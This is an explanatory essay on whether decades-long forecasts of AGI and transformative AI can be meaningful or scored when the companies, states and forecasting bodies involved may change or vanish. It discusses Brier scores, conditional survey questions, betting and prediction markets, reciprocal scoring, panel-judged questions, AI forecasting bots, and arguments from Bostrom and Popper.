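# Are Long-Horizon AI Forecasts Meaningful When Institutions Will Change?

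## What do long-range AI forecasts say, and what exactly might change?

A long-horizon forecast concerns something ten or more years away. Long-horizon forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often extend several decades, sometimes a century, and normally give a probability, such as an 80% chance that a certain kind of AI will exist before 2100. Most concern either artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. Transformative AI is AI that affects society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Because transformative AI is defined by its effects rather than its abilities, either could arrive without the other.

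Officials, investors and the heads of AI laboratories have reason to plan around such forecasts. Yet few of today's companies, laws or research funders are likely to last until 2100 in their present form. The same is true of the organisations that collect forecasts and later check them. How much this matters depends on which change is being considered and on what the forecast probability originally meant.

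### Probabilities and scores

A probability of this kind is a degree of belief. Someone who puts an event at 80% thinks it as likely as drawing a white ball from an urn of eighty white balls and twenty black ones, and would consider 80 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. An 80% probability that people build AGI in the twenty-first century is not a frequency, because that century happens only once.

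Forecasters commonly start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past, and then adjust it. To estimate whether AI research will stall in the next decade, they can count the earlier "AI winters", the periods when it stalled. AGI has no precedent, so forecasting it means using the base rate of events that look similar, such as the arrival of other far-reaching technologies. People disagree about which events are similar enough.

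A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, so one failure at 80% is almost no evidence of poor calibration. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives residents no help in telling which days are more likely to be wet.

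For that reason forecasters also use the Brier score, which rewards people for telling the rainy days from the dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, averaged over all of a person's forecasts:

Brier score = average of (*p* − *o*)²

We can score a forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports results from LEAP, a monthly survey of AI experts and practised forecasters. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of the hardest problems in mathematics, by 2040. If that happens, the median expert scores (0.60 − 1)² =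 0.16; if it doesn't, the score is (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36. Someone who said 30% would score 0.49 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, and someone who says 50% to everything always scores 0.25.

### Dated, open-ended and conditional claims

The Millennium Prize forecast was about a dated claim, a claim that something will happen by a stated year. A dated claim can come true on any day up to its deadline, but it can fail only once the deadline has passed. If people in 2026 score forecasts with a 2040 deadline by whether the event has happened, they can score only those where it has. Counting only those would make anyone who habitually gives high probabilities look more accurate than they are.

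An open-ended claim, such as "people will eventually build machines that can do every human job", has no deadline. No observation can ever show it false, so a forecaster who gives it 99% runs no risk of a bad score.

A conditional forecast is a probability that holds only if a stated condition is met. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers in October 2023 when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". The combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. If a war or a depression stops research in 2035, the condition fails and the forecast is neither right nor wrong. The condition therefore sets aside much of the uncertainty that changing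 institutions create, and a reader who wants the unconditional chance of such machines by 2047 has to account for it separately.

The same survey shows how much a forecast can depend on wording. It asked another group of respondents a question that looks much the same, about when machines could carry out every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. That group's 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the date for tasks. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap, but they point out that the occupations group did not receive the instruction about undisrupted science and first answered questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. The format of the tasks question also mattered. Respondents reached 50% after 17 years when they named a year for each of several fixed probabilities, and after 34 years when they named a probability for each of several fixed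 years.

### Forecasts in late 2026

The eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included a question about AGI for both experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, nearly all of it on questions that resolved within about a year.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists estimated the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI here means a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

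The median expert gave it an 80% chance. If it does happen, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave it an 80% chance and, if it does happen, put the 50% mark slightly earlier, at 2047.

It is easy to misread these figures as an even chance of AGI by 2050. The years are conditional on the event happening before 2100, so one has to multiply:

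- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

The 50% point falls somewhere in the late 2050s. This date is approximate because it combines the medians of two separate answers, and no single panelist may have given both. It is still closer to what the panel said than "AGI by 2050".

The other 20% covers the possibilities that the century passes without AGI, that AGI arrives but the panelists don't agree that it has, and that the panel no longer exists. The chance that a panel will report an event is not the same as the chance that the event will happen. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, showed this for an earlier LEAP question.

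In the same wave, panelists also forecast AI's effect on society by 2040, which is closer to a forecast of transformative AI. They spread their probability over the levels of a scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts on average put 24% on level 9 and 11% on level 10. Together, that is a 35% chance of an effect at least as large as agriculture's, well above the roughly 20% for AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since the 35% comes from averages and the 20% from medians. But the two forecasts are also compatible, because AI could remake an economy well before any one system beats strong professionals in every office occupation and a majority of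 a panel agrees that it has.

Some prominent individuals expect AGI much sooner. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50%, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Legg sets a modest standard for minimal AGI, defining it as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. In his view, full AGI would follow three to six years later and cover the whole range of human cognition, including the ability to develop new scientific theories and compose symphonies.

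As of October 2026, Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years, which Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, translates as roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal AGI. He has proposed testing for it by training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. If minimal AGI came in 2028 and Legg's interval held, full AGI would arrive between about 2031 and 2034, so Legg's forecast for a comparable system is somewhat later than Hassabis's. Hassabis's forecast, at least as Kanchwala reports it, has no probability attached, so it can't be given a Brier score.

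In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) reports two forecasts of an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives around a 20% chance that this will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion above 50%. Both probabilities refer to the same event over the same period, so the two disagree about what will happen.

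It is harder to tell how far Legg, Hassabis and Erdil disagree. All three have worked at the same company, and their headline dates run from 2028 to 2040, but one date is for ordinary competence, another for the full range of the human mind and the last for the automation of work. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that much of the apparent disagreement about AGI comes from differing definitions, but that a good deal remains when people use the same definition, even if they work in the same organisation and look at the same data.

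None of the three individual definitions includes LEAP's cost limit or its requirement that the system be for sale, so Legg's forecast of 2028 and the LEAP median of 2050 could both be right.

### Two senses of "institutions will change"

The objection that makes this subject difficult is that institutions will change before the forecasts fall due. "Institutions" can mean the actors (the companies, states, funders and publics whose conduct decides whether and when anyone builds advanced AI) or the forecasting bodies (the organisations and platforms that produce, collect or score forecasts). A change in the actors makes the event more or less likely, which may change the outcome, *o* in the Brier score. If a forecasting body changes or closes, the event may be as likely as before, but there may be nobody to record *o*.

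Institutional change can make a forecast less accurate or harder to test. Suppose an expert in 2026 gives an 80% chance that AGI will exist by 2100. If the major powers ban the training of more capable AI systems in 2040 and enforce the ban for the rest of the century, that 80% may have been much too high, but people in 2100 can still check whether AGI exists. If there is no ban but the expert panel's host runs out of money in 2040, AGI is as likely as before, but the panel vote that was meant to settle the question won't take place. A long war could have both effects.

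Accuracy is at risk because most of the evidence comes from a single regime, meaning one lasting set of political, economic and physical conditions under which the actors work. Forecasters extend trends in computing power and investment that result from the recent choices of a small number of companies and their lenders. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis largely assumes the current course of investment and improvement will persist, and they list what could end it: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash or regulation. At least the last three depend on how institutions behave, and a specialist in machine learning has no special knowledge of that. Kokotajlo's warning in the conversation with Patel also depends on institutions. He says humanity will probably lose control of AI within a couple of years "unless we substantially slow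 down the AI companies".

Defenders of long-range forecasting can reasonably reply that a probability should already account for everything the forecaster doesn't know, including future governments. If a LEAP panelist answers 80%, the remaining 20% should include the chance that bans, wars or depressions prevent the outcome. On this view, a possible change of regime is one more source of uncertainty, and forecasters should respond to it by giving less extreme probabilities. Sceptics answer that nobody has good grounds for judging which political orders are more likely in the 2070s, so in practice the 80% may be an opinion about technology that assumes institutions stay the same. Two panelists can both answer 80% when only one of them has considered political change, and readers can't tell from the figure which one did.

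Long-range AI forecasts are also hard to test. Sarma and colleagues observe that the field lacks resolved forecasts for judging its calibration, and claims about 2100 will stay unresolved for a long time unless the event comes early. The forecasting bodies are already changing. For the RAND review, researchers had large language models draft most of the text, then checked and revised it. They recommend building the capacity to validate forecasts in several places, including universities, government and international partnerships, so that the work continues over time. LEAP began in 2025 with three years of surveys planned, but its AGI question depends on what its panelists will agree to at some point before 2100.

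## Can a forecast be right or wrong if its judges may be gone?

If a company built AGI in 2090, long after LEAP's last survey, the claim "AGI will exist before 2100" would still be true. But without a panel's verdict, forecasters have less reason to be careful, and nobody can use the result to decide whose other forecasts to trust. Some claims have no date, so they would go untested even if the panel were permanent.

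### Claims that no date refutes

Building machines able to do every human job would confirm the claim that people will eventually build them, but no date can refute that claim because it sets no deadline. Building them would also refute the claim that people never will, which no amount of waiting can establish. The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* that nobody can falsify a bare statement that something exists somewhere, at some time, because nobody can search all of space and time. If humans went extinct before building the machines, the claim that they eventually would build them would be false, but nobody would be left to record that.

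The Brier score gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe only when judges can score both outcomes. If judges can score a claim only when the event happens, the outcome *o* is always 1 and the score is always (*p* − 1)², where *p* is the forecast probability. A forecaster who said 99% gets 0.0001 and one who said 30% gets 0.49. Lower scores are better, so the best policy is to say 100% regardless of one's beliefs.

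An open-ended claim can lose credibility over time, provided the person making it has some view about dates. Someone who says "eventually" and nothing about timing never has to revise. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that the machines will eventually exist and a 60% chance that, if they do, they will arrive before 2100. If the century ends without them, two possibilities remain: late arrival, which had a probability of 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36, and "never", which had 0.10. The forecaster should then believe in eventual arrival at 0.36 / 0.46 = 78%. If the forecaster had said 95% instead of 60%, the figure would drop to 0.045 / 0.145 = 31%.

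### Bets that may never pay

Between the world wars, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed the idea that a probability is a fair price for a ticket. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the odds at which a person would bet on it. De Finetti measured it by the price at which someone would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit if the event happens. Both saw that a person whose prices break the rules of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 80 cents for a $1 ticket on AGI before 2100 and 30 cents for a $1 ticket against it has spent $1.10 and will collect only $1.

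On this account, a probability makes sense for an event that can happen only once, as a forecast about 2100 requires. But the account assumes that somebody pays the winner. De Finetti insisted that the terms of a bet be clear enough for the parties to settle it without argument.

Suppose the organisation selling the tickets may not last. A buyer who thinks AGI is 80% likely, and separately gives the seller a 50% chance of surviving to pay, should offer 0.80 × 0.50 = 40 cents. A buyer who thinks AGI is 50% likely and the seller 80% likely to survive should offer the same price, even though the two buyers disagree widely about AGI.

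If a bank holds the stakes and refunds them when no judge survives to give a ruling, the price of a bet on AGI measures the chance of AGI *given that the judges survive*. De Finetti used bets of this sort, which the parties call off if some condition fails, to define conditional probability. This chance equals the plain chance of AGI only if AGI and the judges' survival are independent. Imagine 100 equally likely futures, 80 of them with AGI. If AGI brings so much upheaval that judges survive in only 30 of those 80, and they survive in 15 of the other 20, there will be a ruling in 45 futures, 30 of them with AGI. A buyer who thinks AGI is 80% likely should then value a bet that pays $1 if AGI arrives at 30 / 45, or 67 cents.

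Defenders of long-range forecasts can answer that the bet was only a way of measuring the belief. Ramsey tied the strength of a belief to how far a person is prepared to act on it, and observed that people bet in this sense whenever they go to the station to catch a train. A government that commissions a power plant with a forty-year life is betting on how much electricity AI will use in the 2060s, and it will gain or lose by that whatever happens to any forecasting platform. So an 80% forecast for 2100 means something if the person who holds it would choose differently at 20%. This seems right as an account of what a forecast means, but it doesn't help anyone test the forecast, since people can act on a badly founded belief for decades before anyone finds out.

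### Questions a clairvoyant could answer

Decision analysts, who advise on choices under uncertainty, use the clairvoyance test, or clarity test, to check whether a forecasting question is clear enough to settle. The test is associated with Ronald Howard of Stanford University. A question passes if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but will not exercise any judgement, could answer it without asking what its words mean.

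Old forecasts vary greatly in how well they meet this standard. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which meets it easily. It also quotes a 1964 forecast that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. As Muehlhauser points out, the internet made that true in different decades depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people.

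LEAP's definition of AGI is far more careful, but even a clairvoyant might be unable to tell whether a system met it. The system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional working at the 2025 standard. Fixing the year is sensible, because the standard would otherwise rise as professionals learned to work with AI. But by 2060 most of the tax lawyers of 2025 will have retired, their successors will have trained with AI from childhood, and the tax code will have changed. An evaluator would have to decide whether the "economically useful" tasks are those of 2025 or those of 2060, and how to treat occupations that no longer exist. The definition also limits running costs relative to human labour, but there is no current wage to compare them with once nobody is paid to do the job. A clairvoyant could say how the system would perform against any given person on any given task, but not which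 people and tasks the definition was meant to cover.

The wording already varies somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute, in a footnote to the announcement of its results, describes the AGI date as the year a commercial system beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is a higher standard on any given task than the 90th percentile.

Forecasts of plain numbers can also be hard to check. Researchers whom Muehlhauser's organisation commissioned to score old forecasts tried to check one from 1967, that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. They found two sources for the true figure, but the sources disagreed substantially and one counted people from the age of 15, so the researchers had to guess. This happened even though few quantities get as much official attention as the American population. In *The AI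 Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) asked an AI forecasting system whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system's forecast was 7%, with a caveat that the result might be impossible to measure because the country does not routinely track colds across the population.

Some of this damage is preventable. A forecasting body could store a set of work tasks today, together with recorded attempts by good professionals of 2025, for evaluators in 2060. Collecting this material would be fairly cheap, but it can't be done later.

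### Registered bets

Even when a question is precise, someone needs a reason to answer it carefully, and a public wager is one old way to provide it. Long Bets, a website that the Long Now Foundation launched in 2002, registers bets that run for at least two years. Both sides pay their stakes at the start, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses. In the site's first bet, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge holds text conversations with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Kapor and Kurzweil staked a total of $20,000 and wrote detailed rules for the contest.

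Unlike a claim that something will happen "eventually", a registered bet has a deadline, named bettors and a penalty for being wrong. The penalty is small, though, and the winner gets satisfaction rather than cash. Each bet also needs someone willing to take the other side, so betting is a slow way to collect probabilities from a few hundred experts. A bet about 2100 would outlive both bettors, so how much it motivated them would depend on how much they cared about their posthumous reputations.

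The most famous wager on the site also illustrates a problem with money. In 2008 the investor Warren Buffett bet the firm Protégé Partners that an index fund would beat a selection of hedge funds over ten years, with $1 million going to charity. The two sides put up about $640,000, or 64 cents for each dollar due in ten years, and bought a bond that would grow to $1 million by the end.

### What a distant dollar does to a market

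On a prediction market people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. For an event next month the price is close to the probability. For an event decades away interest gets in between, because a buyer could have left the money in the bank. At 3% a year, a contract that pays $1 in 50 years, on an event that a buyer believes is 80% likely, is worth

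0.80 × 1.03⁻⁵⁰ ≈ $0.18

The same sum for other beliefs and waiting times gives these prices:

| Believed probability | Pays in 1 year | Pays in 10 years | Pays in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.49 | $0.37 | $0.11 |
| 80% | $0.78 | $0.60 | $0.18 |
| 90% | $0.87 | $0.67 | $0.21 |

The gap between someone who puts the probability at 50% and someone who puts it at 80% is worth 29 cents over one year but only 7 cents over fifty. Trading fees and a little doubt about the exchange's survival could easily outweigh those 7 cents.

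An exchange could fix the low price by investing the stakes and paying the winner with interest. That would bring the 80% contract back to 80 cents, but traders would still have little incentive to correct a wrong price. If the market implies 70% and a trader is sure the right figure is 80%, the trader can expect to earn 3.28% a year by buying and waiting fifty years, against 3% in the bank. That return is the same whether or not the exchange pays interest on the stakes. Even if the market implied 40%, the same trader could expect only about 4.4% a year. Buyers of a contract on AGI face a further uncertainty, because they collect only if AGI exists, and a dollar might then buy far more than it does today or nothing at all.

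Traders don't have to hold a contract to the end. They can buy today and sell in two years if opinion has moved their way, and most of the profit in a long-dated market would come from such trades. But a trader with that plan is forecasting what other traders will think in 2028, and AGI matters only to the extent that it influences them. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared stock-picking to a newspaper beauty contest in which readers win by guessing which faces other readers will choose. Traders can also profit from loose wording. Alexander sees people who exploit the gap between a market's rules and its obvious meaning as a real threat, and that gap could widen over fifty years.

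### Scoring forecasters against one another

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a use for the beauty contest. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong records, split them into separate groups, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. They can then pay the prize within weeks, even if the question is about 2100. Alexander gave the intuition in the 2021 blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if all the teams expect one another to strive for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for them to converge on.

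Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may not settle on their best estimate. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all write zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each of these agreements is stable, because anyone who changes their answer loses the prize. To get the serious estimate, the group needs at least one forecaster, say Anna, who the others know will always do the serious work. Bob and Charlie then do best by doing it too.

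To test the method, the researchers asked people recruited online on 4 and 5 June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people remained. The researchers told one group that its forecasts would be compared with the outcomes, and another that its forecasts would be compared with those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group had no incentive to be accurate. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the people judged by outcomes, −0.52 for those judged by the superforecasters and −0.34 for the control group. A second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, slightly favoured judging by outcomes. So over less than a month, telling people they would be judged by good forecasters worked nearly as well as telling them they would be judged by outcomes.

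Whether this carries over to 2100 depends on the theory's assumption that everyone's information is unbiased. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster's best answer is a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from the others, and a bigger prize puts more weight on the others' answer. If everyone's information is unbiased, a forecaster has no reason to expect the others to differ, so the best answer is their own estimate. Without that assumption, forecasters who expect the others to differ can expect to win less by answering honestly, and nobody loses prize money for an error that everyone shares. Someone who privately puts AGI before 2100 at 60%, and expects the other group to say 80%, should answer 70% if the two weights are equal and 75% if the others' answer gets three times the weight.

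Karger and colleagues acknowledge this danger but reply that forecasters with excellent records have little reason to suspect one another of bias. Those records, however, come from questions that were resolved quickly. Karger and colleagues also address the worry that people will keep private information to themselves. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument works for facts that somebody can look up, but nobody can yet look up the form of government in 2080.

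In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock present such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that the benefit in lives saved would be massive even if the method improved knowledge only one to five years ahead, so their case for it does not depend on its working over a century.

### Leaving the verdict to a panel

A question that fails the clairvoyance test can still be answered if its writers name a person or group to decide. LEAP's majority vote on AGI is one example. Muehlhauser notes that this approach could work for almost any vague forecast, though it would often be too expensive.

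The method's weakness is that a forecaster must predict the judges as well as the event. Someone might think that AGI has an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, that the panel would recognise it 90% of the time, and that the panel would have a 5% chance of declaring AGI by mistake if it hadn't arrived. That person should answer 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 73%. If they also gave the panel only a 50% chance of lasting long enough to vote, their answer should fall to about 37%. If panelists took the question literally, those who gave the median answer of 80% must think LEAP is at least 80% likely to keep polling until AGI arrives. More plausibly, many of them simply said how likely they think AGI is.

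The Forecasting Research Institute has confused a forecast of a vote with a forecast of an event. In LEAP's first survey, in 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and estimated what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each one best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After titotal and another commenter objected, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose that scenario.

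The expected vote share can be far from an expert's own probability. An expert who thinks rapid progress only 10% likely, and who expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% if it doesn't, would expect a share of 0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 15% = 22%, more than double their own probability. Because respondents may have misread the question in the same way as the institute did, the correction cannot recover what they believed. The institute had a respectable reason for wording the question that way, since votes can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid. It could have kept that advantage and still learned what panelists believed by asking for each panelist's own probability first and for the vote afterwards.

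### Forecasting bodies come and go

Bets, markets and panels all need an organisation to hold the money, keep the records or count the votes. The history of *Reciprocal Scoring* illustrates how quickly such organisations can change. Its co-author Joshua Teperowski Monrad worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The university closed the institute in April 2024, less than three years after the paper appeared. Open Philanthropy, which helped fund the research, is now called Coefficient Giving.

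A new name is much less serious than a closure, and Muehlhauser's article is still on the renamed funder's website, with a note that some of its content may be out of date. In 2019 Muehlhauser wrote that the organisation would keep making long-range forecasts about its own work to learn eventually whether such forecasts are feasible. The plan can only work if staff in the 2030s still care about the answer.

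A small annual risk of closure adds up over decades. If a forecasting body has a 3% chance of closing in any year, its chance of lasting from 2026 to 2100 is 0.97⁷⁴, or about 10%. If the annual risk is 1%, its chance is about 48%.

Losing a forecast's original judges matters little if strangers can score it from a public record. A 1972 forecast put the concentration of carbon dioxide in 2000 at 380 parts per million. Anyone with an internet connection can confirm that the actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was somewhat too high. LEAP's AGI question can't be scored this way once LEAP is gone, because it refers to LEAP's own panelists.

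### Forecasters that are machines

During 2026 the forecasters themselves began to change. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, in which entrants predict on new topical questions each week (Metaculus, 2026). In the spring cup, people took the first two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third. Alexander reports that Metaculus users then put the chance of a bot winning in the summer at 15%. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot was in first place on 20 August. AI agents held five of the top ten places at about that time.

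A high place in one cup depends a good deal on luck. Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026. The last gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot.

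The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate test. However, its human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate from them statistically, which it admits becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It cites a small sample from its own client work and the large margins by which professionals used to win on Metaculus, but those margins have since almost vanished. Good Judgment is still right that the Metaculus questions are short-term and so can support only limited conclusions.

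The questions are very short-term by the standards of this subject. According to Metaculus, the spring comparison used 99 questions that settled between January and May. A typical question from that season was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Parity on such questions means that machines have caught up with the best people at forecasting a few months ahead. If nobody knows how much of a superforecaster's skill remains when forecasting fifty years ahead, the same uncertainty applies to a machine of equal skill.

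AI systems make long-range forecasts cheap. The estimate about colds took five minutes and cost Alexander $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars. At the AI's price, researchers can word a question about 2100 in a thousand ways and look for contradictions, such as a higher probability that something happens by 2050 than by 2100. But consistent answers may still be wrong, and so may answers on which several forecasters agree. A second AI system gave 8.8% for the colds question and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, but all of them could draw on much the same published evidence. Reciprocal scoring would be especially vulnerable, because two systems built on the same model could predict each other's answers closely even if neither could predict anything about 2100.

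Metaculus also instructs its own bots to put extra weight on the status quo "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is excellent advice for forecasting Tesla's next quarter, but the answer to a question about AI in 2100 depends on how fast the world will change, which is itself in dispute.

Alexander met this difficulty when he asked two of the AI systems how likely the United States and China are to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. Alexander's movement has put money and effort into winning such a treaty. He decided that the question was outside the range where these systems have proved reliable, but conceded that it looked bad to reject them the first time their forecasts conflicted with his worldview. He cannot tell from tournaments that last a few months whether the 1% reflects sound judgement about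 governments or a tendency to favour the status quo.

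## Is "eventually" easier to forecast than "by 2050"?

AGI is at least as likely to arrive eventually as by 2050, because "eventually" includes every date up to 2050. But people who find "eventually" easier to forecast usually make the stronger claim that they have good grounds for being nearly certain AGI will arrive, even though it could do so at almost any time. No observation could refute that claim, but it could still be correct.

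### Knowing the destination but not the date

In January 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in the magazine *Omni* that "we will soon create intelligences greater than our own". He called this event a singularity because he thought nobody could foresee what lay beyond it. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that Vinge was surer that it would happen than of how, and thought the technical process both unpredictable and unimportant. He still allowed for an exception if there was a nuclear war. In a passage reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he says that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs such a war in between to keep the world intelligible. In 2007 he gave a talk titled "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" to the Long Now Foundation, the host of Long Bets, according to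 *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, a page on his website.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that distant events are not always harder to predict than near ones. It may be hard to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, yet easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours. He applies this to inventions in his "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Funders can bring one capability forward and neglect another, but as instruments and understanding improve, the neglected one becomes so easy to develop that even a tiny effort is enough. On this view, institutions affect when and in what order people obtain these capabilities, but not which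 ones they eventually obtain.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false if a capability is physically possible but too difficult for any amount of effort to achieve, or if people could develop it but never do, even while other research continues. He also points out that people may obtain a capability without using it, so the conjecture supports forecasts of AGI better than forecasts of transformative AI, which depend on what society does with the technology. AGI that a government built and kept in a laboratory would satisfy the conjecture but not LEAP's definition, which requires a system that people can buy.

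Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute separate "easy calls" from "hard calls". Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) is about superintelligence, AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare their position to that of the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard could see that a bomb was possible and would matter (an easy call), but he could not have known that the first one would be ready to test in six years (a hard call). As evidence that dates are hard calls, they cite the Metaculus community's forecast for the first "truly general AI", which moved from 2049 to 2033 between 2021 and 2023. A change that large shows how unreliable the dates were, but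 it gives no reason to doubt that such AI will arrive.

The Szilard example favors "eventually" forecasts because he turned out to be right. A fair test of whether such forecasts are easy would also count the technologies that informed people were certain would come but never did. Szilard also knew that a chain reaction would drive the explosion. The nearest equivalent for AGI is the human brain, which proves that matter can be arranged to do everything people do, but not that engineers will find an arrangement they can build.

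A better argument that "eventually" is easier to forecast is that the forecaster can ignore temporary disruptions, including institutional ones. Someone forecasting for 2050 has to allow for every recession, war and moratorium that might delay research past that year. If a treaty halted AI development for fifty years and then collapsed, most forecasts for 2050 would be wrong, but the open-ended forecast could still come true.

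### Popper's objection

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, quoted in the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Karl Popper claimed to have shown "for strictly logical reasons" that nobody can predict the future course of history. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains the second premise by saying that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Anyone who could work out the exact content of a future discovery today would already have made it.

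This argument applies less to AGI than it seems to. AGI's arrival depends on discoveries that nobody has yet made, but people can predict that something will be discovered without knowing what it will be. Szilard foresaw an atomic bomb without being able to design one. Popper's argument is also about scientific prediction, and someone who gives AGI an 80% chance does not claim to have derived that figure from a law. Bostrom sets a lower standard, holding that the future is predictable to some degree as long as there are grounds for calling some probabilities more reasonable than others. So Popper's proof rules out predicting the next century's history in detail, but it doesn't rule out giving a probability that AGI will be part of it.

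Popper's argument about conditional predictions is harder to answer. He observed that most scientific predictions have the form "if X happens, Y will follow." Astronomers can predict an eclipse unconditionally only because they combine such laws with observations of the current positions of the sun, earth and moon, and because the solar system is isolated and repetitive. Human society is neither, so people who prophesy its future tend to rely on trends, which can change or reverse when the conditions that produced them change.

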